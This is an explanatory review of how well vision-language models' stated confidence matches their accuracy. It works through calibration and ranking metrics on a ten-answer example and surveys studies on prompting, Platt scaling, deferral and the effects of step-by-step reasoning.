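| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
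|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 32.5 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |
| All (average 88%) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 28 points |

The last row measures overconfidence directly: the average confidence is 28 points above the accuracy. Expected calibration error, the score that Xuan and colleagues and many others use, instead compares confidence with accuracy inside groups of answers with similar confidence, called bins. It averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

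ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. With one bin for each confidence level, this gives

ECE = 0.8 × |0.625 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.28.

The expected calibration error matches the overall gap here only because the model is overconfident in both bins. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can have the same expected calibration error as an overconfident one. A paper has to report the direction too if it is to show overconfidence.

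Root-mean-square calibration error, which Phan and colleagues use, squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √(0.8 × 0.325² + 0.2 × 0.10²) = √0.0865 ≈ 0.294.

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this figure is never lower than the expected calibration error for the same bins. Some papers report it as a percentage, which here is 29%.

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages over all the answers:

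- five right answers at 95%: 5 × (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0125
- three wrong answers at 95%: 3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 2.7075
- one right answer at 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- one wrong answer at 60%: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

The total is 3.24, and dividing by ten gives 0.324. The three confident errors account for more than four fifths of it.

A model minimises its expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 95% gives about 0.36. Xiao and colleagues include the same squared difference between stated confidence and correctness in their training reward.

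*AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, expresses the Brier score as the squared RMS calibration error plus a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels, weighted by the share of answers at each level. For the ten answers, it is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2375. Adding the squared RMS calibration error of 0.0865 gives the Brier score of 0.324. Refinement is low when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the Brier score partly reflects how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

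### Scores for ranking answers

A user who can double-check only a few answers needs discrimination more than calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level.

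The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs:

- right at 95%, wrong at 95%: 15 ties, worth 7.5
- right at 95%, wrong at 60%: 5 correctly ranked pairs, worth 5
- right at 60%, wrong at 95%: 3 wrongly ranked pairs, worth 0
- right at 60%, wrong at 60%: 1 tie, worth 0.5

AUROC is 13 / 24 ≈ 0.54. The stated confidences are almost no help in finding the errors.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the answers a user accepts, against coverage, the share of answers accepted. Accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Accepting only the answers given with 95% confidence reduces coverage to 80% but lowers risk only to 37.5%, because one of the two discarded answers was right.

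Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Risk can vary widely when only a few answers remain, so Welch and colleagues use a more stable version, which measures accepted errors as a share of all questions. In the example, that share is 30% at 80% coverage and 40% at full coverage, and the area is 0.19. Random ranking would give 0.20 and perfect ranking 0.08. Unlike AUROC, this area also falls when a model simply becomes more accurate.

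The prediction rejection ratio removes most of that dependence on accuracy by comparing the model's ranking with the random and perfect ones. Malinin and Gales define it in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). They replace a model's answers with correct ones, starting with the least confident, and plot how the error rate falls. The ratio is the area by which the model's ranking improves on random order, divided by the area by which a perfect ranking does:

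(0.20 − 0.19) / (0.20 − 0.08) ≈ 0.08.

A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A negative ratio means that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information as AUROC.

Other papers use the same name for different calculations. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which studies programs that turn sentences into graphs, removes the doubtful outputs instead of correcting them and tracks the average quality of the rest. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when a language model should hand over a decision, stops after rejecting half of the outputs, because the quality of a small remainder can look artificially good. For the ten answers, removing instead of correcting gives about 0.07, and stopping halfway gives about 0.09. These differences are small but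 may be larger elsewhere, and ratios from two papers are comparable only if both used the same procedure.

Ding and colleagues use simpler scores that count each answer as either confident or not. If the dividing line is 90%, the model in the example is confident and wrong on three questions out of ten, which they call an overconfidence of 0.3. This is a different use of the word, since even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes be confident and wrong. For token probability and agreement, they had to choose the dividing line using separate questions with known answers, and a line that works for one kind of question may not suit another.

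### Why one score is not enough

Two other models might also get six of ten questions right. One reports 60% confidence every time, while the other reports 99% for each right answer and 98% for each wrong one.

| Model | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60%, as above | 0.28 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.54 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

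(These figures use ten equal bins, which puts 98% and 99% together.)

The model that always reports 60% has no calibration error, yet its confidence does not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues use this case to argue that calibration is not a sufficient test of confidence. The model also has the lowest Brier score of the three, so reporting that score alongside the calibration errors would not reveal the problem, but AUROC does.

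The model that reports 98% or 99% scores worst on every measure except AUROC, even though its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who knew to reject every answer below 98.5% would never accept an error, but one who took the percentages at face value would trust all ten answers.

A low calibration error and a high AUROC together do not show that a model is accurate or useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that always answers incorrectly and always reports 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of zero. In many applications, no answer would be better than that model's wrong one. Calibration scores rarely capture the choice between answering and abstaining, because researchers often exclude abstentions. Xuan and colleagues, for instance, computed calibration error on factual questions using only the questions the model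 attempted.

### Bins, ties and small samples

Calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. Xuan and colleagues use 10 bins, and Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width. Other papers sort the answers by confidence and put an equal number in each bin. *AugMix* puts 100 in each, and *AssertBench* (2025), a test of self-assertion in language models, puts 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, sets the corresponding parameter to 40 for its 398 problems.

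Wide bins can hide calibration errors because underconfidence and overconfidence in the same bin partly offset each other. Suppose a model reports 91% confidence on ten answers and gets all of them right, then reports 99% on another ten and gets eight right. With 20 equal-width bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.19, and the calibration error is 0.14. With ten bins, both groups fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 90%, so the calibration error drops to 0.05.

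Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Each contains few answers, so chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. Gaps count as positive in either direction, so chance tends to raise the score of a well-calibrated model. If a perfectly calibrated model has only two answers in its 60% bin, its accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the expected gap is 0.29. With 50 answers in the bin, the expected gap falls to about 0.055.

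AUROC can be even less stable in a small sample. In the ten-question example, it would have risen from 0.54 to 0.70 if the right answer at 60% had been wrong, and fallen to 0.36 if the wrong answer at 60% had been right. Changing one answer can therefore make the model's confidence look moderately informative or actively misleading. The evidence of overconfidence is firmer, since a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get five or fewer out of eight right less than 1% of the time. Ten questions are enough to strongly suggest overconfidence, but too few to measure it or to judge how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

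Models often report the same few round numbers, which makes it harder to group their answers into bins by confidence. In tests by Matta and colleagues, nearly all the stated confidences were at the extremes of the scale, leaving most equal-width bins empty. Gani and colleagues also found that their models' confidence fell in a narrow range, and switched to bins with equal numbers of answers.

With equal-sized bins, the calibration error can depend on the order of the data when many answers have exactly the same confidence, because the program must split identical values between bins. If a model reports 95% confidence on 100 answers and gets 80 right, its calibration error should be 0.15. But if the program makes two bins of 50 and the data file lists the right answers first, the bins have accuracies of 100% and 60%. The expected calibration error then rises to 0.20, and the RMS error to 0.25.

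Ties affect ranking scores as well. AUROC counts each tied pair as half, but a rejection curve needs the answers in order, and confidence alone can't order eight answers that are all at 95%. Depending on how the program orders the ties, the rejection ratio for the ten answers could range from −0.58 to 0.75. Careful researchers average over the possible orders or state how they broke the ties.

Calibration error also depends on how the questions were chosen. Phan and colleagues kept questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains the low accuracy. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the final 2,500 questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89%. When a model gets nearly everything wrong, its calibration error is close to its average confidence. This result shows that the model did not recognise how hard the questions were, but not how overconfident it would be on everyday charts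 and photographs.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A model guessing among four options should report 25% confidence, not 0%. Asking how likely its answer is to be correct should elicit the higher number, while asking whether it knows the answer may elicit the lower one. In the earlier example, lucky guesses raised accuracy from 66.5% to about 75%, so a model that correctly reported a 66.5% chance of having worked out the answer would look underconfident by about 8 points.

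Lucky guesses also limit AUROC. Suppose a model correctly works out 60 of 100 answers and reports 100% confidence in them. It guesses the other 40, reports 25% confidence, and gets ten right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, yet its AUROC is 0.93, because the ten lucky guesses have the same confidence as the 30 wrong ones.

Agreement across samples is misleading at the low end. With ten samples and four options, the most common option must receive at least three votes, so agreement can't fall below 30% even if the model picks at random. Random picks would reach 40% or more about four times in five. Agreement of 40% may therefore look like partial knowledge when the model has none.

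Free-form answers largely avoid this. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### One number for two steps

All of these scores compare confidence with whether the final answer is correct. When a model has to read a diagram and then reason from it, they cannot show which step caused an error.

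Suppose that, of the eight answers given at 95% confidence, the three wrong ones all came from misreading the diagram, and the model's reasoning was sound in all eight. Its confidence was then 5 points too low for its reasoning and 32.5 points too high for its reading of the diagrams. If the model had instead read every diagram correctly and made three reasoning errors, these gaps would be swapped. The calibration errors, Brier score and AUROC would be the same in both cases, even though a sharper image might help in the first and only a check of the calculation might help in the second.

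Xuan and colleagues tried a two-stage prompt that asks for two confidence scores. The model first describes the image and reports its confidence in the description, then does the task and reports its confidence in the answer, taking the first score into account. They calculated calibration error using only the final confidence and the final answer. To evaluate the first score, someone has to judge whether each description is right, as Tufino and colleagues did by hand for their physics test. Most collections of image questions have no such labels, so when Xiao and colleagues wanted to train visual confidence separately, they had to use an estimate computed from the model's own outputs.

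If a model gives separate confidences for its reading and its reasoning, researchers could also check whether they are consistent with its confidence in the whole answer. Its confidence that both steps are right should equal its confidence in the reading multiplied by its confidence in the reasoning given that reading. Matta and colleagues ran a similar test on text questions that require two facts in succession. Stated confidence came within 0.06 of the product on average, but this is weak evidence of consistency because nearly all the values were close to 1. Agreement across samples varied more and missed the product by 0.26. On 31% of the questions, the model's answers agreed more across samples on the full question than on its second half alone, even though the prompt for the second half supplied the first fact.

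## How well does stated confidence match accuracy on visual questions?

On most visual tests, models from 2024 to early 2026 reported confidence levels far above their accuracy, often by 20 to 50 percentage points. Xuan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, asking ten models to reason step by step and then state their confidence as a percentage. The table shows six of the models on three of the tests. MMMU-Pro contains expert-level questions from many subjects, while MathVista and MathVision contain mathematics problems with diagrams. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error.

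| Model | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 50.0%, 0.242 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7%, 0.174 | 48.5%, 0.388 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4%, 0.245 | 46.7%, 0.474 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 47.9%, 0.485 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.9%, 0.466 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7%, 0.496 | 45.5%, 0.418 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

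Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the study's calibration curves show that the models other than o3 were overconfident across most of the confidence scale. For such models, adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, was right on about a quarter of the MathVision problems but reported an average confidence of about 91%.

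OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use images within their reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that this improves calibration. Accuracy alone can't explain o3's better calibration, since o1 came within 4 points of it on MMMU-Pro but had five times its calibration error. But the evidence that visual reasoning is the cause is thin. It comes from two models made by one company that has not published how they work, as the researchers acknowledge. The two models also differ in calibration on MathVision, where o4-mini was less than 4 points behind o3 in accuracy but had three times the calibration error. The study can't identify what made o3's stated confidence more reliable.

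Training a model to reason in text had a smaller and less consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL, an open-weight model, had a lower calibration error than the ordinary version on MMMU-Pro (0.433 against 0.492) but a higher one on factual questions about images (0.476 against 0.421).

### The same problem as a picture and as text

Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, which presents each problem both as a picture and as text. For instance, a question about a function comes with either its graph or its formula. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had a calibration error of 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. For o1, the figures were 0.187 and 0.007.

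With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 60% of these problems correctly, but its implied average confidence was about 96%. That confidence would have been about right for the text version, where the model had no diagram to misread. The result looks much like the worked example, in which a model's 95% confidence reflects its reasoning but doesn't account for errors in reading the diagram.

The excellent score on text is less impressive than it seems, because the mathematics problems were easy in text form and a model that always reported high confidence would have scored well on them. On the chess problems, which were hard in either form, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an error of 0.534 with text and 0.724 with pictures. It probably reported high confidence on almost every problem, so its error was higher with pictures because more of its answers were wrong.

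A picture does not always increase overconfidence. Ding and colleagues asked models factual questions, such as how many humans have landed on Mars, and either named the planet or showed a picture of it. They asked each model to say only whether it was certain. DeepSeek-VL2 was certain but wrong on 32% of the text questions and 21% of the picture questions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was certain but wrong on about 14% of both. Both models were less accurate with pictures but also said more often that they were uncertain. Ding and colleagues think this shows that the models are aware of a weakness in combining text and images, although a general habit of hedging about pictures would produce the same results.

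Confidence was least reliable when the question was printed in the image. Ding and colleagues printed each question at the bottom of the picture, and the share of certain but wrong answers rose to 37% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 57% for DeepSeek-VL2. Xuan and colleagues also found worse accuracy and calibration with questions printed in the image, even for o3 and o4-mini. Someone who photographs a worksheet instead of typing the question should therefore trust the model's stated confidence less.

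### Larger and newer models

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly, but its confidence can rise just as fast. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of questions about medical images, mostly radiology. When comparing model sizes, they measured confidence by how much a model's answers agreed across 20 samples.

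Every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points. In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy rose from 56% at 2 billion parameters to 65% at 32 billion, but confidence rose from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at 30 points. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. The gap was wider on open-ended questions than on questions with fixed answers such as yes or no.

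The most recent calibration figures for newer commercial models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions by Phan and colleagues. Scale AI ranks models on the test and computes a root-mean-square calibration error from each model's stated confidence. These results date from 18 February 2026, so they don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
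|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

The last column adds the first two numbers to give an upper limit on average confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root-mean-square error. GPT-4o's error of 89% implies an average confidence close to 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro therefore reported lower confidence than GPT-4o on these questions and also answered more of them correctly. Higher accuracy alone could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower error.

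These scores include the image questions, since models that can't take images are ranked separately on the text questions alone. But only about 14% of the questions have an image, and the ranking gives no separate calibration figure for them, so a model could be much more overconfident about images than its overall score suggests. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look more overconfident than it is, because confident correct answers get marked wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

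### Prompts that ask for caution

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, and researchers have tried many versions. Xuan and colleagues used a two-stage prompt that asks the model to describe the image before answering. On the picture version of IsoBench, this prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL 72B's calibration error from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. Adding calibration error to accuracy, as before, shows that average confidence fell only from about 97% to 93.5%, so half of the improvement in calibration came from better answers.

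Asking the model to rate its answer in a second turn, without the description, lowered its confidence slightly more, to about 92.5%. But its accuracy fell to 52.3%, and its calibration error was 0.402. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed a similar pattern. Its calibration error was 0.467 with the ordinary prompt, 0.436 with the second-turn rating and 0.424 with the two-stage prompt.

Asking a model to describe an image before reasoning about it can make confident errors less common on some questions and more common on others. When Ding and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, its share of certain but wrong answers on MMMU-Pro fell from 38% to 17%, mostly because its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. On the factual questions, which used simple pictures, that share rose from 14% to 21%. They suggest that a long description of a simple picture gives the model a false sign of competence.

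Dang and colleagues compared six ways of asking models for their confidence, including a role-play prompt that asks the model to act as a cautious, humble expert and tells it that 100% should be rare. Most scores still fell between 95% and 100%, including many for wrong answers. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and an InternVL model gave somewhat more varied scores under the role-play prompt and under a prompt that asked for a range, but their scores still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

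On MathVista, Dang and colleagues report calibration errors above 20 points for every open-weight model under every prompt, but their tables contain one exception. MiniCPM-V-2.6 had an error of 15 points when it gave its confidence as a range. Its accuracy under that prompt was 61%, compared with 41% to 43% under the other three prompts in the tables, while its implied confidence hardly changed. Changing how a model reports confidence would not normally improve its mathematics so much, so the result is weak evidence that the prompt worked.

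Results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, show that a fall in calibration error can be misleading.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine each option privately | 68.6% | 20.5 points | 0.55 |
| Give a range | 73.8% | 16.8 points | 0.76 |
| Reason step by step | 79.0% | 7.0 points | 0.54 |
| Play a cautious expert | 80.4% | 6.7 points | 0.57 |

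Calibration error was a third as large with the cautious-expert prompt as with the first prompt, which seems to be mainly because the model answered more questions correctly. Accuracy and calibration error add up to between 86 and 91 in every row, which suggests that average confidence barely changed. The prompt that asked for a range had the second-worst calibration error but by far the best AUROC.

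Threats and challenges did not work reliably either. Ding and colleagues told models that they would be punished for being certain of a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL 7B then gave more confident wrong answers on all three question sets, and on the factual questions their share rose from 14% to 21%. DeepSeek-VL2 improved modestly. Within the Qwen family, the warning reduced overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter model but had little effect on the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that small models follow instructions less well when they also have to process images.

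In another version, the researchers told the model "I don't think your answer is right" before asking whether it was certain. They scored how often certainty matched correctness, counting an uncertain wrong answer as a match. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score rose from 33% to 81%. But the model answered only about 18% of these questions correctly, so it would have scored about 82% by calling every answer uncertain. LLaVA-1.5 did roughly that, rejecting all its answers when challenged. On the two sets where Qwen was right nearly half the time, the challenge lowered its score, from 55% to 53% and from 56% to 49%.

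### Stated confidence against other signals

Measures that don't depend on the model's own report might do better than prompting. In the study by Ding and colleagues, DeepSeek-VL2's stated certainty matched correctness on 28% of questions about everyday photographs, while token probability matched on 63% and agreement across samples on 65%.

This comparison favours the other two measures, whose cut-offs the researchers had tuned on questions with known answers. When they asked for a stated probability and tuned its cut-off in the same way, the match rose to 61%. Much of the apparent weakness of stated confidence therefore arose because DeepSeek-VL2's numbers were too high, and a suitable cut-off made them nearly as useful as its token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three measures were within 4 points of one another on the photographs even without this adjustment.

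Dang and colleagues found that the better measure of confidence depends on the test. Their models answered with only an option letter, so no chain of thought could inflate the token probabilities. On MMBench, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all seven models, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 against 0.46 to 0.78. On the harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better for four of the open-weight models. InternVL2.5-4B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.32, well below chance, while its stated confidence reached 0.78.

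Some of the paper's other figures should be read with caution. It reports a calibration error of 55 points for GPT-4o's token probabilities on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and attributes this to the difficulty of the task. But the ranking scores next to that figure imply that the option with the highest token probability was correct only about 21% of the time, while the paper lists GPT-4o's accuracy on AI2D as 68%. An error in matching probabilities to options would explain this discrepancy better than extreme overconfidence.

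### Rescaling confidence after the fact

Because overconfidence is so regular, a simple correction can remove most of it without changing the model. Platt scaling, a method from 1999, takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong and fits a curve that turns the reported confidence c into a corrected one:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·c + d)),

where a and d are numbers chosen to fit the marked answers.

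For the earlier example of ten answers, the best fit is a ≈ 1.46 and d ≈ −0.88. The curve turns 95% into 62.5% and 60% into 50%, the model's actual accuracy at each level, and would turn a new answer at 80% into about 57%. On these ten answers the calibration error drops from 0.28 to zero. AUROC stays at 0.54, because the curve always rises and so leaves the answers in the same order. (A real test would need new answers, since the curve was fitted to these.)

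Byun and colleagues ran that test on the medical questions, fitting the curve on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Averaged over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The most helpful prompt, which asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each, reduced the open-ended figure only to 0.356. With bins of equal size, the error after Platt scaling was about 0.10 for both kinds of question, so the correction was less complete than the first figures suggest, though still much larger than any gain from prompting.

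A correction of this kind depends on the questions used to fit it. If a hospital fits the curve on clear scans and then uses the model on blurred ones, answers given at 95% confidence may be right far less often than the corrected figure of 62.5%. The hospital may not be able to detect this from the model's stated confidence, which can stay nearly flat as images degrade.

The correction needs a second piece of information about each answer to improve the ranking as well. Dang and colleagues combine stated confidence with token probability, the agreement between the two, and two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities are. They fit a non-negative weight for each, then shift all the results so that average confidence equals accuracy on a separate set of marked answers. In one example, a model stated 99% confidence that a colony on a map was South Carolina, while its token probabilities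 favoured Georgia, the right answer. Such a disagreement lowers the combined score.

The method reduced InternVL3.5-8B's calibration error on MMMU-Pro from 42 points for stated confidence to 2.4. But its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60, and MiniCPM-V-2.6's fell from 0.58 to 0.46, worse than chance. In most other cases, AUROC stayed close to that of the better single measure. Combining the measures mainly corrects the scale of the numbers, as Platt scaling does.

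Byun and colleagues had more success with a signal that comes from the image. They sampled ten answers to the original scan and ten to a slightly altered copy, used both sets to estimate how likely the answer was to be a hallucination, and added this score to the Platt formula. Two answers with the same stated confidence could then get different corrected values. On open-ended questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.71 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Results were mixed on questions with fixed answers, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ranking got slightly worse. The method needs few labeled examples, and 10 to 25 provide most of the benefit, but it requires 20 extra replies for each question.

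### Deferring geometry questions

Confidence scores are often used to decide whether a model should answer a question or pass it to a person or a stronger model. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, describe the aim as answering as many questions as possible while staying within a user-set error rate. Two equally accurate models can differ in whether they achieve this.

*Cheap When Confident*, a 2026 paper, compares stated confidence with accuracy for Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B on 40 multiple-choice problems from MathVerse, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. Both models answered 67% to 69% of the problems correctly. On wrong answers, average stated confidence was 70% for Claude Haiku and 94% for Pixtral. Keeping only the 60% of answers in which Claude Haiku was most confident raised its accuracy from 72% to 80%, and keeping only the top 40% raised it to 86%. Pixtral's accuracy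 did not exceed 75% at any confidence cut-off.

A model can be highly confident in its wrong answers and still allow deferral, as the earlier model that always reported 98% or 99% shows. Pixtral's problem is that it gave 63% of its answers exactly the same score, its highest. That is about 25 of the 40 answers, and at 75% accuracy at least six of them were wrong. No cut-off can separate the wrong answers in this group from the right ones. Platt scaling can't either, because it would give all 25 the same corrected score.

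If a user accepts one error in five, Claude Haiku could answer about 60% of these questions, but no cut-off on Pixtral's stated confidence would keep its errors within that limit. Token probability or agreement across samples might help separate answers to which Pixtral assigns the same confidence, but the study did not report either.

The study also tried to improve the models' confidence estimates by adding their earlier answers to the prompt over four rounds. One version used the answers a model had been most confident in, and the other used answers that had been checked and found correct. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, a companion paper, reports that the choice between the two made no detectable difference to accuracy or calibration, and that showing the models verified answers never reduced their confidence in wrong ones.

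With only 40 questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Claude Haiku's results have the same limit, since 40% coverage is 16 answers and one more error would lower the accuracy by 6 points. Pixtral's ties are firmer evidence because they depend only on the scores it gave, not on which answers were right.

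## Does step-by-step reasoning make overconfidence worse?

Step-by-step reasoning makes token probability a much poorer guide to which answers are wrong. It has a mixed effect on the confidence models state, and it usually makes agreement across samples more informative. The most direct evidence involving images comes from Welch and colleagues, who gave the same models the same questions with and without a chain of thought.

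### Four datasets, with and without reasoning

The study covered four open-weight models: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Two of its datasets, MathVista and the image-only part of MMMU-Pro, require several steps of reasoning. Answering the questions in OK-VQA takes outside knowledge as well as the photograph. Oxford-IIIT Pet, which tests identification of cat and dog breeds, served as a control because reasoning adds little to that task.

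The main score was the prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista. The last column is for its Thinking variant, which reasons without being prompted to.

| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 |
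| Mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Sampled sequence probability | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.036 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.395 | 0.181 | −0.045 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement across ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Accuracy (single answer) | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |

The first five measures come from token probabilities. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities in an answer. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, averaged across positions. The sampled versions average the log-probabilities of ten sampled answers.

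Prompted reasoning raised accuracy by almost 7 points and halved the rejection ratio for sequence probability. The Thinking variant was the most accurate, but its token probabilities ranked its answers about as well as chance. The rejection ratio for agreement, by contrast, roughly doubled.

On the other datasets, prompted reasoning changed the same model's results as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Sequence probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement |
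|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

Across the four models and four datasets, prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for sequence probability in all 16 combinations. On MMMU-Pro, however, the Thinking variant of the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher ratio for sampled sequence probability than the ordinary model (0.556 versus 0.447). Prompted reasoning raised the ratio for agreement for all four models on the other three datasets but lowered it for all four on the pet breeds, so Welch and colleagues overstate their results when they call agreement reliable on every dataset.

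The calibration errors in the paper's appendix are more relevant to overconfidence than the rejection ratio, which measures discrimination (lower is worse). With reasoning, the expected calibration error of sequence probability grew in 13 of the 16 combinations. InternVL3-9B's error on MathVista rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while its accuracy hardly changed, so its average confidence almost certainly rose.

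With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's calibration error on MathVista rose only from 0.214 to 0.224. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average sequence probability rose from about 85% to about 93%, roughly as much as its accuracy did. Reasoning therefore barely changed how overconfident the model was on MathVista, but it made the model's confidence much less useful for finding errors.

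Step-by-step reasoning may still help someone who filters answers by token probability. On MathVista, it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) from 0.143 to 0.126 because the model made fewer errors overall. On OK-VQA, where reasoning lowered accuracy, the area rose from 0.167 to 0.208.

### How the answer becomes predictable

Welch and colleagues attribute the change to implicit answer conditioning, which makes "10" nearly certain once a chain has reached "40 minus 30". Suppose the model in the bar-chart example is uncertain whether the second bar is at 25 or 30. If it answers immediately, it splits its probability between 15 and 10, so the probability of its answer can reflect its uncertainty about the bar. If it reasons first, it settles on a reading when it writes "the second bar is at 30", before it reaches the answer.

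The doubt belongs to an earlier point in the text, where nobody measures it. In symbols, the probability of an answer given a picture is

P(answer | picture) = Σ P(chain | picture) × P(answer | chain, picture),

where the sum runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. Token probability after reasoning is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model happened to write.

Suppose the model reads the bar as 30 in 60% of its chains and as 25 in the other 40%, and each reading leads to the matching answer with probability 0.99. After a reading of 30, the token probability of the answer 10 is 0.99. Over all chains, the probability of 10 is about 0.59 (0.6 × 0.99). Each sample starts a new chain, so agreement across samples estimates this second number and can stay informative when token probability does not.

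By this account, confidence rises whether or not the answer is right. The account is incomplete, because an equal rise for every answer would leave their ranking by confidence unchanged. The rise probably varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how strongly the reasoning favors one answer. It also pushes most probabilities close to 1, where small differences in wording can change the ranking.

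### Testing the explanation

Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning chains went with lower confidence, even after they controlled for correctness. This does not fully rule out the possibility that added text raises confidence, because hard questions tend to produce both long chains and low confidence. In a more convincing test within single chains, they cut off Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on MathVista at successive points and computed the probability of the answer it would eventually give. That probability grew at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

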